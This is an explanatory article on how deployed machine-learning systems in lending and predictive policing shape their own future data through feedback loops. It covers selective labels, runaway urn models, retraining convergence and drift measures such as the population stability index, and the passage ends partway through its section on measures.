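# Human oversight of AI systems that influence their own future data

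## How a deployed system comes to shape its own data

A machine-learning model is a program that derives a rule from past records and applies it to new cases. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, and video platforms use them to choose what to show next. When an organisation acts on a model's predictions, it often changes what later records show. The standard theory behind these models assumes instead that the source of the records stays the same whatever the model predicts. A bank, for example, gets repayment records only from people it lent to. Police who patrol the streets where a model forecasts crime then record more crime there.

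A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs influence the data that people later use to run, judge or retrain the same system. A loop is not necessarily a fault. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) simulated several loops on an imaginary video platform. Some made an existing distortion worse, but one gradually corrected the platform's initial underestimate of one group's interest in a video. So a person in charge of such a system has to find out both whether there is a loop and what effect it has.

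### Once round the cycle

A lender that makes small consumer loans is one example. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) calls the lender's version of the cycle an "acceptance loop", and most of the steps below follow that paper.

The lender starts with initial data, which are records of past loans showing what it knew about each applicant and whether the applicant repaid. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a microlending company whose records all came from applications that human loan officers had decided. Such data are "initial" only in that they predate the system, and they already reflect the officers' preferences. A person can inspect all of these records without time pressure, and can look up the officers' rules if anyone wrote them down. But the records don't show how applicants would react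 to different rules. As Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulating Eutopia*, ordinary credit data sets are snapshots taken under a single fixed acceptance policy.

The lender's developers use these records to fit a scorecard, a model that estimates each applicant's probability of default. At this stage, a person can see how accurate the scorecard is on records the developers held back for testing, which come from the same accepted borrowers.

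The lender then approves everyone whose estimated risk is at or below a chosen threshold. This decision is the easiest step to watch, since the application, score and verdict are all on the screen. Staff can also step in here, and their interventions affect the data the lender later collects. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of officers who refuse applicants with a County Court Judgment (a British court order to pay a debt) whom the scorecard would have approved. If the judgment is not among the scorecard's inputs, the gaps in the later repayment data depend on information the model doesn't have, which makes statistical correction much harder. Logging overrides and the reasons for them takes little effort and helps guard against this problem.

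The decision then affects people. The standard example, used in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate to match, and so causes the default. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial at a Mexican bank that assigned 144,000 existing cardholders to interest rates between 15% and 45% for 26 months. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, against a base of 19%, but made no difference for the newest borrowers. Mexican central bank regulators had predicted an average drop of 8.6 points. Higher rates did cause some defaults on these cards, but the effect was a good deal weaker than the standard example suggests.

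The trial could measure the effect because it assigned interest rates at random. An ordinary lender sets rates by score, and its staff see only that customers on high rates default more often. They would see that pattern if the score had correctly identified riskier customers, but also if the high rates themselves had caused the defaults.

Months later, the lender learns whether the approved applicants repaid, but not whether the rejected applicants would have. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are visible only for the cases that the system, or its user, chose to examine, admit or treat. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), which uses bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

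D'Amour could easily check the new model where it was stricter than the loan officers, because the officers had made the loan and the repayment was on file. But there was no repayment record for people whom the model would have approved and the officers had refused. Nasraoui and Shafto (2016) had described the same asymmetry for recommender systems in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*. A filter that shows users only what it rates highly can collect evidence that a favoured item was a mistake, but never that a rejected item was good. Nasraoui and Shafto call the items that users never see a blind spot.

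Kozodoi and colleagues could study how applicants whom a real lender would normally reject repay their loans, because the lender, the fintech company Monedo, had approved 1,967 applications in Spain at random. Of the loans Monedo had approved in the normal way, 39% went bad, meaning the borrower missed payments for at least three consecutive months. In the random sample, 66% went bad. Much of that gap exists because the scorecard screens out risky applicants, as intended. But this screening also makes accepted borrowers a misleading sample for judging how the scorecard will perform on new applicants. In a simulation by the same team, a test on accepted cases put the share of bad loans among future approvals at about 1.4%, while a test on a representative sample of applicants put it at about 21%.

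Finally the developers retrain: they add the new records to the old ones and fit the scorecard again. Some notation will help from here on. Write $D_0$ for the initial data and $B_t$ for the batch, the data that the lender adds in period $t$ (a month, say). The augmented data after $t$ periods are the union of everything so far:

$$A_t = D_0 \cup B_1 \cup B_2 \cup \dots \cup B_t .$$

For the lender, the labelled part of each $B_t$ consists of approved applications only, so $A_t$ grows but still lacks outcomes for roughly the same kinds of applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues ran their simulated loop for 500 rounds. The scorecard improved because it had more data, but its share of bad loans averaged about six percentage points higher than that of a scorecard also trained on the outcomes of refused applicants, which only a simulation can supply. The ordinary performance chart would have shown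 the steady improvement but not this gap.

### Five ways back in

The lending example combines several feedback loops. Pagan and colleagues distinguish them by which part of the pipeline the decision alters. They checked their scheme against 24 papers on the subject, and it covered the cases they found.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up in the first place | A voice assistant misunderstands non-native speakers, who stop using it, so later recordings come mostly from native speakers |
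| Individual | What the person is actually like | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | What the records show about the person | A borrower repays a loan and the credit score goes up |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | An employer finds out how good a candidate is only after hiring that candidate |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |

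The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. A college that publishes its admission rule may lead some students to learn more and others to drill for the entrance test. Drilling changes the test score but not the student's real preparation. Pagan and colleagues call both cases adversarial because people are responding strategically to get a better decision, and they concede that much of the literature does not distinguish between the two.

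The difference between the sampling loop and the ML model loop matters more for oversight. In the ML model loop, a refused applicant still leaves a row in the lender's files, with the outcome blank, but in the sampling loop, someone who never applies leaves no row. Palit and colleagues built a lending simulator in which a group's application rate depends on the approvals and refusals it has seen. In one set of runs, the lender aimed to approve creditworthy men and women at equal rates. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. The simulator assumes this discouragement, so the result is not evidence of how real applicants behave, but it shows how a lender could meet a sensible-looking target while part of its population gradually disappears from its data.

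All five loops can operate at once in lending, but retraining does not by itself create a loop. Pagan and colleagues do not count an ML model loop if every case enters the training data regardless of the decision. A decision that changes an outcome closes a loop only if someone uses that outcome again.

### Drift and its causes

Drift is any change over time in the data a system receives, whatever the cause. The performative effect is the part of that change caused by the system's own predictions or decisions. The word comes from "performativity", the term in economics and sociology for predictions that influence what they predict. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital. Its patients grow older as the population ages, which has nothing to do with any model. If the hospital installs a system that sorts incoming patients by urgency, the pattern of arrivals may change too, and that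 change would be a performative effect.

The Mexican trial suggests how large a mistake it could be to attribute all drift to a feedback loop. Castellanos and colleagues matched the cardholders to their employment records and estimated that losing a job raised the probability of default by 7.6 percentage points over the next eighteen months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point interest rate cut over a period of the same length. A lender that blames its scorecard for a rise in defaults during a recession will be mostly wrong about the cause.

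The reverse mistake is possible as well, as a little algebra makes clear. Take any figure of interest, such as the default rate, and call it $m$. Let $m_0$ be its value in the initial data, $m_t$ its value in period $t$ with the model in use, and $m_t^{*}$ the value it would have had in period $t$ if the lender had carried on with its old procedure. Then

$$m_t - m_0 = (m_t^{*} - m_0) + (m_t - m_t^{*}).$$

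The left side is drift. The first bracket on the right is outside change, and the second is the performative effect. Suppose defaults rise from 10% to 14%, and a recession alone would have taken them to 13%. The drift is four points, and the system accounts for one of them. Now suppose defaults stay at 10% through the same recession. The default rate shows no drift, yet the system has lowered defaults by three points. Because $m_t^{*}$ describes something that did not happen, it can't be determined from the drift alone and usually has to be estimated from some sort of comparison group.

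A deployed system can shape its own data even if it is never retrained. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes this with a "distribution map", a function that takes a model and returns the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. The map gives a distribution even for a model that is never updated, and that distribution may differ from the model's training data. In the paper's simplest example, a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. Drivers would still switch if the service's software were frozen. Similarly, a frozen credit scorecard continues to determine who builds up a credit history, and those histories become inputs when the same people apply again.

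Good accuracy is no reassurance, because a deployed system's predictions can help cause the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that it is always possible to find accurate predictions efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable. If a lender's forecasts come true month after month, the lender may have understood its customers or may have pushed them into the predicted outcome, and the accuracy of the forecasts doesn't show which.

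### Two levels of human oversight

Human oversight means assigning people who have the information, competence and authority to monitor a system and to correct or stop it. In practice, this covers two different jobs. One is to approve or reject individual decisions, as when a loan officer looks at an application and its score, then confirms or overrides the decision. The other is to monitor the whole system over months, tracking who applies, who gets approved, what happens to them afterwards and how all of this compares with the period before the system was deployed.

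Reviewing individual applications is useful, because a good loan officer will catch a mistyped income or a case the model was never built for. But even a careful officer cannot see a feedback loop in a single current file, because a loop is a pattern across many cases and several periods. Suppose applications from one neighbourhood fall from 50 a month to 40, and ten officers share them equally. Each officer's share falls from five files to four, and none of them sees the ten missing applications. The files that do arrive look normal, and their credit scores may already reflect the lender's earlier decisions without any indication in the file. The officer also does not usually learn how a decision turned out, since repayment takes months and a refusal produces no outcome. Each approval can therefore be defensible on the information available while the data as a whole become steadily less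 representative of the population.

Adding up the cases helps only if someone also compares them over time. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) describes lending's move from individual loan officers to models and says the most common fairness check is the ratio of a protected group's approval rate (or interest rate) to a reference group's. If 1,000 people from each group apply in January and the lender approves 400 from each, the ratio is 1. If only 500 people from one group apply in December and the lender approves 200 of them, while the other group's numbers stay the same, the ratio is still 1, even though half as many people from the first group are applying. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a thesis that reprints the five-loop classification, makes the broader criticism that many fairness audits examine a model's outputs at a single point in time and so miss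 feedback effects.

Monitoring a system over months requires different records from reviewing a single file. The reviewer needs dated batches, a record of which model version made each decision, both refused and approved applications, and the log of officers' overrides. Most importantly, the lender has to keep the initial data, $D_0$, unchanged. Teams that frequently retrain may overwrite their training set with each new version, and once the initial data are gone, they have no data from before the system for comparison.

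## When a loop runs away and when it settles

A team that has kept its initial data can compare them with each new batch, but the changes it should expect depend on how the loop behaves over time. A runaway loop is a feedback loop whose distortion keeps growing. Other loops shift the data for a while and then settle, often far from where they started. A simple model of a runaway loop comes from predictive policing, in which police use past crime records to forecast crime and decide where to send patrols, and a simple model of a loop that settles comes from the theory of retraining.

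### An urn for two neighbourhoods

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, imagined an officer who can visit only one of two areas, A and B, each day. The officer chooses by drawing a ball from an urn of red balls for A and black balls for B, then puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. The balls represent crime records, and the draw represents a forecast that sends out patrols in proportion to past records. Crimes in the other area that day add no balls to the urn.

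The model idealizes the police by assuming that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, with no prejudice in what they notice or write down. The goal is for each area's share of the patrols to match its share of the crime.

Let $x$ be A's current share of the balls, and let $a$ and $b$ be the true rates, meaning the chance that a visit to A or to B turns up a crime. The officer goes to A with probability $x$ and finds a crime there with probability $a$, so a new record from A arrives with probability $xa$. For B the figure is $(1-x)b$. The expected share of A in the next record is therefore

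$$s(x) = \frac{xa}{xa + (1-x)b}.$$

Suppose the rates are 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B. A's true share of the crime is then 0.6/1.1, or 54.5%. Suppose past records overstate this and put A's share at 70%. The formula gives 0.42/(0.42 + 0.15), so 73.7% of new records come from A, which pushes its recorded share up further. The share also rises if past records are correct, because at 54.5%, A supplies 59.0% of the new records. New records match the true split only if the officer visits the two areas equally often.

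Subtracting $x$ from $s(x)$ shows why this continues:

$$s(x) - x = \frac{x(1-x)(a-b)}{xa + (1-x)b}.$$

If A has the higher rate, this is positive for every share between 0 and 100%, so A's share tends to rise until B gets no patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1, however small the difference in rates. With rates of 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the 11% area. If the rates are exactly equal, the share settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so no one can learn from the records that the two areas are alike.

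"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. Suppose the urn in the 0.6 and 0.5 example starts with 100 balls, 70 of them for A. If no ball ever leaves, A's share reaches 90% only when the urn holds about a quarter of a million balls, because each new record makes up less of the total. If the forecast instead uses only the latest batch of records, the odds in favour of A grow by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, with every batch, and A's share passes 90% after eight batches. A reviewer who wants to know how fast a loop could run away should therefore find out how far back the training data go.

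### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple repair. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball has the other colour. At a 70% share for A, this keeps 30% of the finds from A and 70% of the finds from B. A new record from A now enters the urn with probability $x \cdot a \cdot (1-x)$, and one from B with probability $(1-x) \cdot b \cdot x$. The common factor $x(1-x)$ cancels, so A's share of the accepted records is $a/(a+b)$ for any current share $x$. In the example, that is 0.126/(0.126 + 0.105), or 54.5%, which is the true figure.

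The repair wastes data, discarding 59% of all finds at a 70% share and 83% at a 90% share. The police could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from more heavily patrolled areas, a standard method in survey statistics. Neither method works once patrols to B have stopped completely, because there are then no records from B.

The repair changes only what goes into the forecasting program, so a police force can apply it without seeing the code of the software it has bought. But the force needs to know whether a patrol produced each record and how likely a patrol was to be in the area at the time. An origin label on each record, showing how it was collected and whether the system played a part, would supply this information. The repair also relies on the generous assumption about police behaviour. If officers write down minor offences in A that they would ignore in B, accepting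 fewer records from A restores the split of what officers write down, not the split of crime.

### Crimes that residents report

Police records also include crimes that residents report, and these can come from an area with no patrol in it. Let $w_d$ be the weight of crimes that officers discover and $w_r$ the weight of crimes that residents report, with the two adding up to 1. If residents report crimes in proportion to the true rates, A's expected share of the new records becomes

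$$\frac{a(w_d x + w_r)}{a(w_d x + w_r) + b(w_d(1-x) + w_r)}.$$

With equal weights and a current share of 70%, this comes to 61.1%, so the new records now pull the share down. The share settles at 56.8%, a little above the correct 54.5%. If discoveries count nine times as much as reports, it settles at 71.3%. Reports from residents thus keep the loop from running away, but it still settles at the wrong share, and the size of the error depends on the mix of records.

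Ensign and colleagues point out that their assumption about residents is strong, since patrols may influence who calls the police. They also warn that only the records of officers' discoveries should be thinned, because residents' reports don't have the problem that thinning corrects.

### The Fundamental Rights Agency's simulation

*Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes two simulations of invented cities with more variables than the urn model. The researchers set the true distribution of crime, how often residents report crimes, and how easily patrols detect them. They kept these settings fixed during a run while the allocation of patrols changed, and measured distortion as the gap between that allocation and the true distribution of crime.

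Some of the settings came from real cities. The researchers assumed about 200 crimes of a given type per month and a reporting rate of 20%, close to the 22.3% that a survey of crime victims found in Barcelona in 2019. The forecast was usually updated once a week. Other settings were guesses, including the assumption that a police visit made a crime five times as likely to enter the records. This guess is important because the loop exists only to the extent that patrols produce records.

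The first simulation had two districts and divided patrols between them in proportion to the forecast. FRA compared naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method, with a rule that copied each district's share of past records. In one test both districts had the same amount of crime, but 80% of the patrols started in district 2. Under the copying rule, the split stayed at 20/80 throughout. Under naive Bayes, district 2 had all the patrols after about 40 weeks.

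The loop ran away with Naive Bayes even when crime and patrols started equal. All the patrols ended up in district 1 in five of the ten runs and in district 2 in the other five. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. FRA attributes the result to overfitting, in which a model treats chance differences in its training data as real patterns. In most uses of machine learning, fresh data would expose such a mistake, but here the mistaken forecast moves the patrols, which then bring back records that agree with it.

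The copying rule also ran away when the true crime rates differed and residents reported only about 10% of crimes or none. Higher reporting rates weakened the loop as long as they were the same in both districts. When one district's reporting rate was more than twice the other's and true crime was nearly equal, the district with less crime could end up with most of the patrols. Similarly, with no reports from residents, all the patrols could go to a district that had less crime but more of the kind that officers can see from the street. Checking the forecasts against police records would not catch either error, because the records contain the same error.

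The second simulation was closer to commercial software. It used a model borrowed from earthquake research, in which each crime temporarily raises the risk of further crimes nearby, and it sent five times as many police to the areas with the highest forecasts as to the others. In one test, 25 areas had the same amount of true crime, but five had more crime on record at the start. Over the first year, the forecasts rose in those five areas and fell in the rest. In the second year, the pattern did not change, apart from random fluctuations. Someone who began monitoring then would have seen stable forecasts and no sign of a loop.

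FRA also ran this model with initial records that matched true crime exactly. After a year the forecasts still exaggerated crime in the top areas, as they did with car-theft figures for Berlin's 138 subdistricts. Cleaning up the historical data is therefore not enough, and FRA found that single measures of this kind did little. Regularisation, a mathematical restraint on extreme forecasts, helped somewhat, but it must be set carefully because too much makes the forecasts useless. Higher reporting rates also helped. FRA recommends combining these measures with the thinning of records that Ensign and colleagues proposed.

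In both simulations, patrols followed the forecast automatically. FRA stresses that real officers and commanders would interpret and question it. That could slow a loop, but it could also make one worse if officers expect more crime in the areas the forecast flags.

### Oakland and Los Angeles

*To Predict and Serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, used real police records to simulate the policing of drug crime in Oakland, California. As Ensign and colleagues describe it, Lum and Isaac ran the records through the published algorithm behind PredPol, the best-known commercial forecasting program. They estimated where people actually used drugs by building a synthetic population of likely users from public-health data. Then they simulated patrols that followed the forecasts, and fed the crimes that officers found back into the algorithm. The forecasts moved far from the estimated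 pattern of drug use and kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods, which were disproportionately poor or home to minorities.

Ensign and colleagues reused these data in their urn. Police had recorded 609 incidents in Oakland's busiest region and 7 in another region chosen at random, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimated drug use in the two regions was 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. The busiest region should therefore have received 61.0% of the patrols that the two shared, or 56.7% when paired with the second-busiest region. In both cases its share in the urn went to 100%. Each ball in these runs had a 1% chance of vanishing every round. Ensign and colleagues report similar results when no balls vanish, though the arithmetic above suggests that the change would then be much slower. With the repair, the urn approached the correct shares.

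They also ran the PredPol algorithm itself for a simulated year, 300 times. Its forecasts varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct shares. After the repair, the forecasts hovered around the correct shares but remained noisy.

The Oakland study shows that this algorithm can amplify an existing pattern of patrols when it learns from officers' own discoveries and the police follow its recommendations. The study can't show that this happened in Oakland, because Lum and Isaac simulated the patrols and had to estimate the true pattern of drug use.

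A feedback loop can form even without biased records. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, and a loop was visible by the tenth day. No loop formed when background reporting was higher and patrols added fewer records. When patrols added no records, the algorithm correctly treated the crimes as random. Chapman and colleagues attribute the loop to the choice of model. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, object that the last test changed the data but not the model. The objection seems right, and it points to a practical remedy. A police force can stop feeding patrol discoveries into a forecast more easily than it can redesign the forecast.

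The main contrary evidence comes from a real deployment. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013, targeting burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Every day, an algorithm and a human crime analyst each marked twenty small boxes on a map of the division. A random draw decided which map officers received, and they did not know that there were two kinds. The algorithm learned afresh each morning from the previous 365 days of crime reports. At the average amount of patrol time, its maps led to a 7.4% drop in crime.

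In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) examined who was arrested during the trial. They found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes, but those boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third (8.5% against 14.9%). Two of the three authors were co-founders and directors of PredPol, as they disclose in the published version.

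Unlike the simulations, this trial had real officers, real arrests and a random comparison, but its design is poorly suited to finding a feedback loop. Days using the algorithm's map were randomly mixed with days using the analyst's, so both maps drew on the same growing file of crime reports. Any distortion that built up over the months would have reached both maps. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not guarantee that the two kinds of day were independent. Semsar and colleagues add that the arrest study did not examine where police concentrated after long use of the algorithm. The analyst also worked from past crime data. If both maps led to equally biased arrests, the trial would have found no difference, and Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased at all.

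The type of crime could also explain why the Oakland and Los Angeles results differ. Most records of burglary and car theft exist because a victim called the police, so a patrol adds few records. If the patrol deters thieves, fewer crimes are recorded and the area drops in the next day's ranking. Fybish and Susnjak call this a self-negating loop, as opposed to a self-fulfilling one. Drug crime, by contrast, is recorded largely when officers go looking for it. The two results are therefore compatible, and Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts use arrests or crimes that leave more to an officer's discretion.

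Newer tests of the policing loop are still mostly simulations. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive policing with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending patrols to the areas with the most recorded crime. Both produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it could become the more biased of the two in a longer run. In some cases the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. A monitor should therefore not assume which group a loop will harm, and should compare a new system with the practice it replaced, which may also have had a loop.

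*FairSense* (2025) also tests a policing loop on artificial crime incidents. A master's thesis, *Feedback Loops in AI-Based Decision-Aid Systems*, extends the simulations to other police software and again finds that loops amplify existing biases. For real deployments, Chapman and colleagues cite a 2021 investigation by Dhruv Mehrotra and colleagues, which found that the use of predictive software in US cities correlated with heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods. A loop could produce that correlation, but so could records that were biased from the start. Telling these apart would require dated batches of data from before and after deployment.

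### Retraining that settles

Nothing in the urn counteracts a growing share, but in many other systems people respond only partly to a prediction, so the loop's effect shrinks with each round.

Suppose a repair firm predicts how many minutes a job will take and shows the prediction to its technicians. Without a prediction, a job takes 10 minutes on average. When technicians see a prediction, they adjust their pace, and the average becomes 10 minutes plus half the prediction. Each month the firm resets the prediction to the previous month's average. The first prediction is 10, based on jobs done without one, so jobs then take 15 minutes. The next prediction is 15, and jobs take 17.5. Both the prediction and the average approach 20 minutes, the only prediction that equals the average it produces, since 10 plus half of 20 is 20.

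| Batch | Prediction in use | Average outcome | Change from the batch before | Distance from the initial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | none | 10 | | |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.38 | 0.63 | 9.38 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 19.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 |

An alarm that compares each batch with the previous one would soon stop going off. By the tenth month the batches barely change, and the predictions are almost perfect. Only a comparison with the initial data reveals that jobs now take twice as long as they did before the firm started predicting.

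Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the original *Performative Prediction* paper, worked out when retraining settles in general. Write $\theta$ for the numbers that define a model, and $L(\theta', \theta)$ for the average loss, or error, that a model $\theta'$ would have on the data that appear when $\theta$ is in use. If $\theta_t$ is the model in round $t$, retraining picks as $\theta_{t+1}$ the model that would have done best on the data from that round:

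$$L(\theta_{t+1}, \theta_t) \le L(\theta', \theta_t) \quad \text{for every model } \theta'.$$

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\frac{\varepsilon \beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, the most they can move when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two data sets is the least average distance that the points of one must shift to turn it into the other. The number $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. People must react to the model weakly enough that each retraining moves it less than the one before. Each round then multiplies the gap to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For the repair firm, with squared error as the loss, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2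 and $\varepsilon$ is one half, so the gap halves each month.

If jobs instead took 10 minutes plus 1.2 times the prediction, the predictions would go 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep accelerating. If technicians reacted against the prediction, so that jobs took 10 minutes minus half of it, the predictions would go 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle near 6.7. The loop settles if the ratio of each change to the one before stays below one in size, and runs away if it stays above one. In real data, noise and outside drift blur this ratio, so a monitor would need many batches to estimate it.

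The condition is also hard to check in advance. Developers choose the loss function, so they can work out $\beta$ and $\gamma$, but $\varepsilon$ depends on how people react. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit data but had to invent the applicants' reactions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that repeated retraining has no guarantee of converging when the condition fails. Such a system won't necessarily run away, though.

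The amount of past data matters here, as it did for the urn. The repair firm used only the latest month, but many teams retrain on all their old and new data. If the firm averaged everything since the start, with equally large batches, its predictions would go 10, 12.5, 13.75, 14.5. The fourth batch would differ from the third by only 0.4 minutes, but the prediction from all the data, including that batch, would still be almost five minutes short of 20. The firm would need about four times as much data to halve the remaining gap. Small changes between batches can therefore mean either that a loop has almost settled or that old data is slowing it down.

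### When settling is no comfort

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, though another model might have lower error on its own data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model is close to the model with the lowest such error when people's reactions are weak and the loss function is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case where retraining converges to the model with the highest such error. This happens when $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, where convergence is still guaranteed.

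When decisions depend on a cutoff, retraining can alternate forever between two predictions. Suppose a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less, and suppose every student graduates with help and fails without it. If the model predicts 0% for everyone, they all get help and graduate, so the retrained model predicts 100%. Now nobody gets help and everyone fails, so the next model predicts 0% again. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example. Someone who compared only every second batch of students would see no change.

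*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) argues that such jumps are common in practice. It cites data from Wisconsin public schools, where the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff for extra help. These data come from a real system, but they bear on one assumption of the theory, that small changes in a model have small effects, and do not test whether retraining there settles.

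Farina and Perdomo also propose keeping the successive models and choosing among them at random. They prove that this mixture becomes stable however people react, provided the models come from a "no-regret" learning method, one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Retraining on all past data also steadies the predictions in the school example, where they go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and approach 0.5.

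They conclude that common learning methods naturally prevent runaway feedback loops. But their result concerns a narrower kind of runaway than the one in the urn. A mixture is stable in their sense if no single model would do better on the data the mixture generates. If a forecast sends every patrol to area A, crime is recorded only in A, and the forecast can pass that test even when area B has nearly half the crime.

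## Comparing the initial data with the augmented data over time

A forecast can stop changing even though the data behind it has come to differ greatly from the initial data. To notice this, someone has to compare the initial data with the records added since, on a regular schedule and in the same way each time. The calculations are short. Keeping the right records from the start is harder, because nobody can reconstruct most of them later.

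### What to keep

The comparison needs a read-only copy of the initial data, along with the definition of every column. Without the definitions, a column's switch from years to months will look like a huge change in the population. If the organisation has to delete personal records after a while, it can keep counts for each category instead, but analysts can then make only the comparisons that someone thought of in advance.

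Each record added after deployment needs an origin label. A police force could use one label for calls from residents, another for incidents found by patrols that the forecast sent, and a third for incidents found by patrols in the area for another reason. A lender could mark whether the score, an officer's override or a random draw led to the loan. The person or program that creates the record has to add the label right then, because a year later a burglary report looks the same however it reached the police.

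Each record should also show which version of the model was in use. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, requires auditors to log the model's identifier, snapshot date and access point with every query. They can then estimate how much a new version changed the answers, which would otherwise look like unexplained noise. The files deposited for one of the paper's own data sets lack this information, which suggests that it easily goes missing.

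Finally, the organisation should store each case's probability of being selected, such as the chance that a patrol was in the area that day. An analyst needs this figure to give less weight to records from heavily patrolled areas.

### Four measures and one example

Suppose a police force has 8,000 initial crime records, half from area A and half from area B. It then starts using a forecast to decide where to send patrols, and the first new batch contains 2,000 records, 70% of them from A.

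The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where it is the most widely used measure of this kind, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). An analyst sorts the records into categories and works out each category's share. If category $j$ has share $q_j$ in the initial data and $p_j$ in the new data, then

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

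Both factors in a term have the same sign, so a gain in one category can't cancel out a loss in another. In the example, area A contributes 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.067, and area B contributes 0.102, for a total of 0.17. By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The batch is therefore above the 0.1 threshold for a warning but below the 0.25 threshold for action.

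These lines have no statistical basis, as Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out. The same index can be pure chance in a small batch and unmistakable in a large one. If the initial data contain $n$ records, the batch contains $m$, and nothing has changed, then

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\mathrm{PSI}$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are categories. Ba credits this result to Yurdakul and Naranjo. With two areas, chance alone pushes the figure above 3.84 only 5% of the time. For 8,000 initial and 2,000 new records the multiplier is 1,600, so any index above 0.0024 is more than chance would usually produce. For a batch of just 20 records, 14 of them from A, the line would be 0.19, and an index of 0.17 could easily be luck.

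Some analysts misapply the formula by treating the initial shares as exact and multiplying by $m$ alone. Ba calculates that with five categories and two samples of equal size, this error raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31%. Large batches also cause a problem, because almost any difference in them is statistically significant. With the numbers above, a rise in A's share from 50% to 52.5% would count as significant, so an analyst has to decide separately whether a change of that size matters.

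The index has two further weaknesses. It registers nothing when records move around within a category, so for a numerical column such as income, the result depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries. It also becomes infinite if a category is present in one data set and absent from the other. That is awkward for anyone monitoring a feedback loop, since an area that drops out of the records altogether is the most important case to catch. Ba recommends a relative of the index, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, when some categories are small:

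$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left( p_j \ln\frac{2p_j}{p_j+q_j} + q_j \ln\frac{2q_j}{p_j+q_j} \right).$$

A term with $p_j = 0$ causes no trouble here, and the total never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance needs no categories. Let $F_0(x)$ be the share of initial records with a value of at most $x$, and $F_t(x)$ the same share in the new batch. The distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

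$$D = \max_x \left| F_t(x) - F_0(x) \right|.$$

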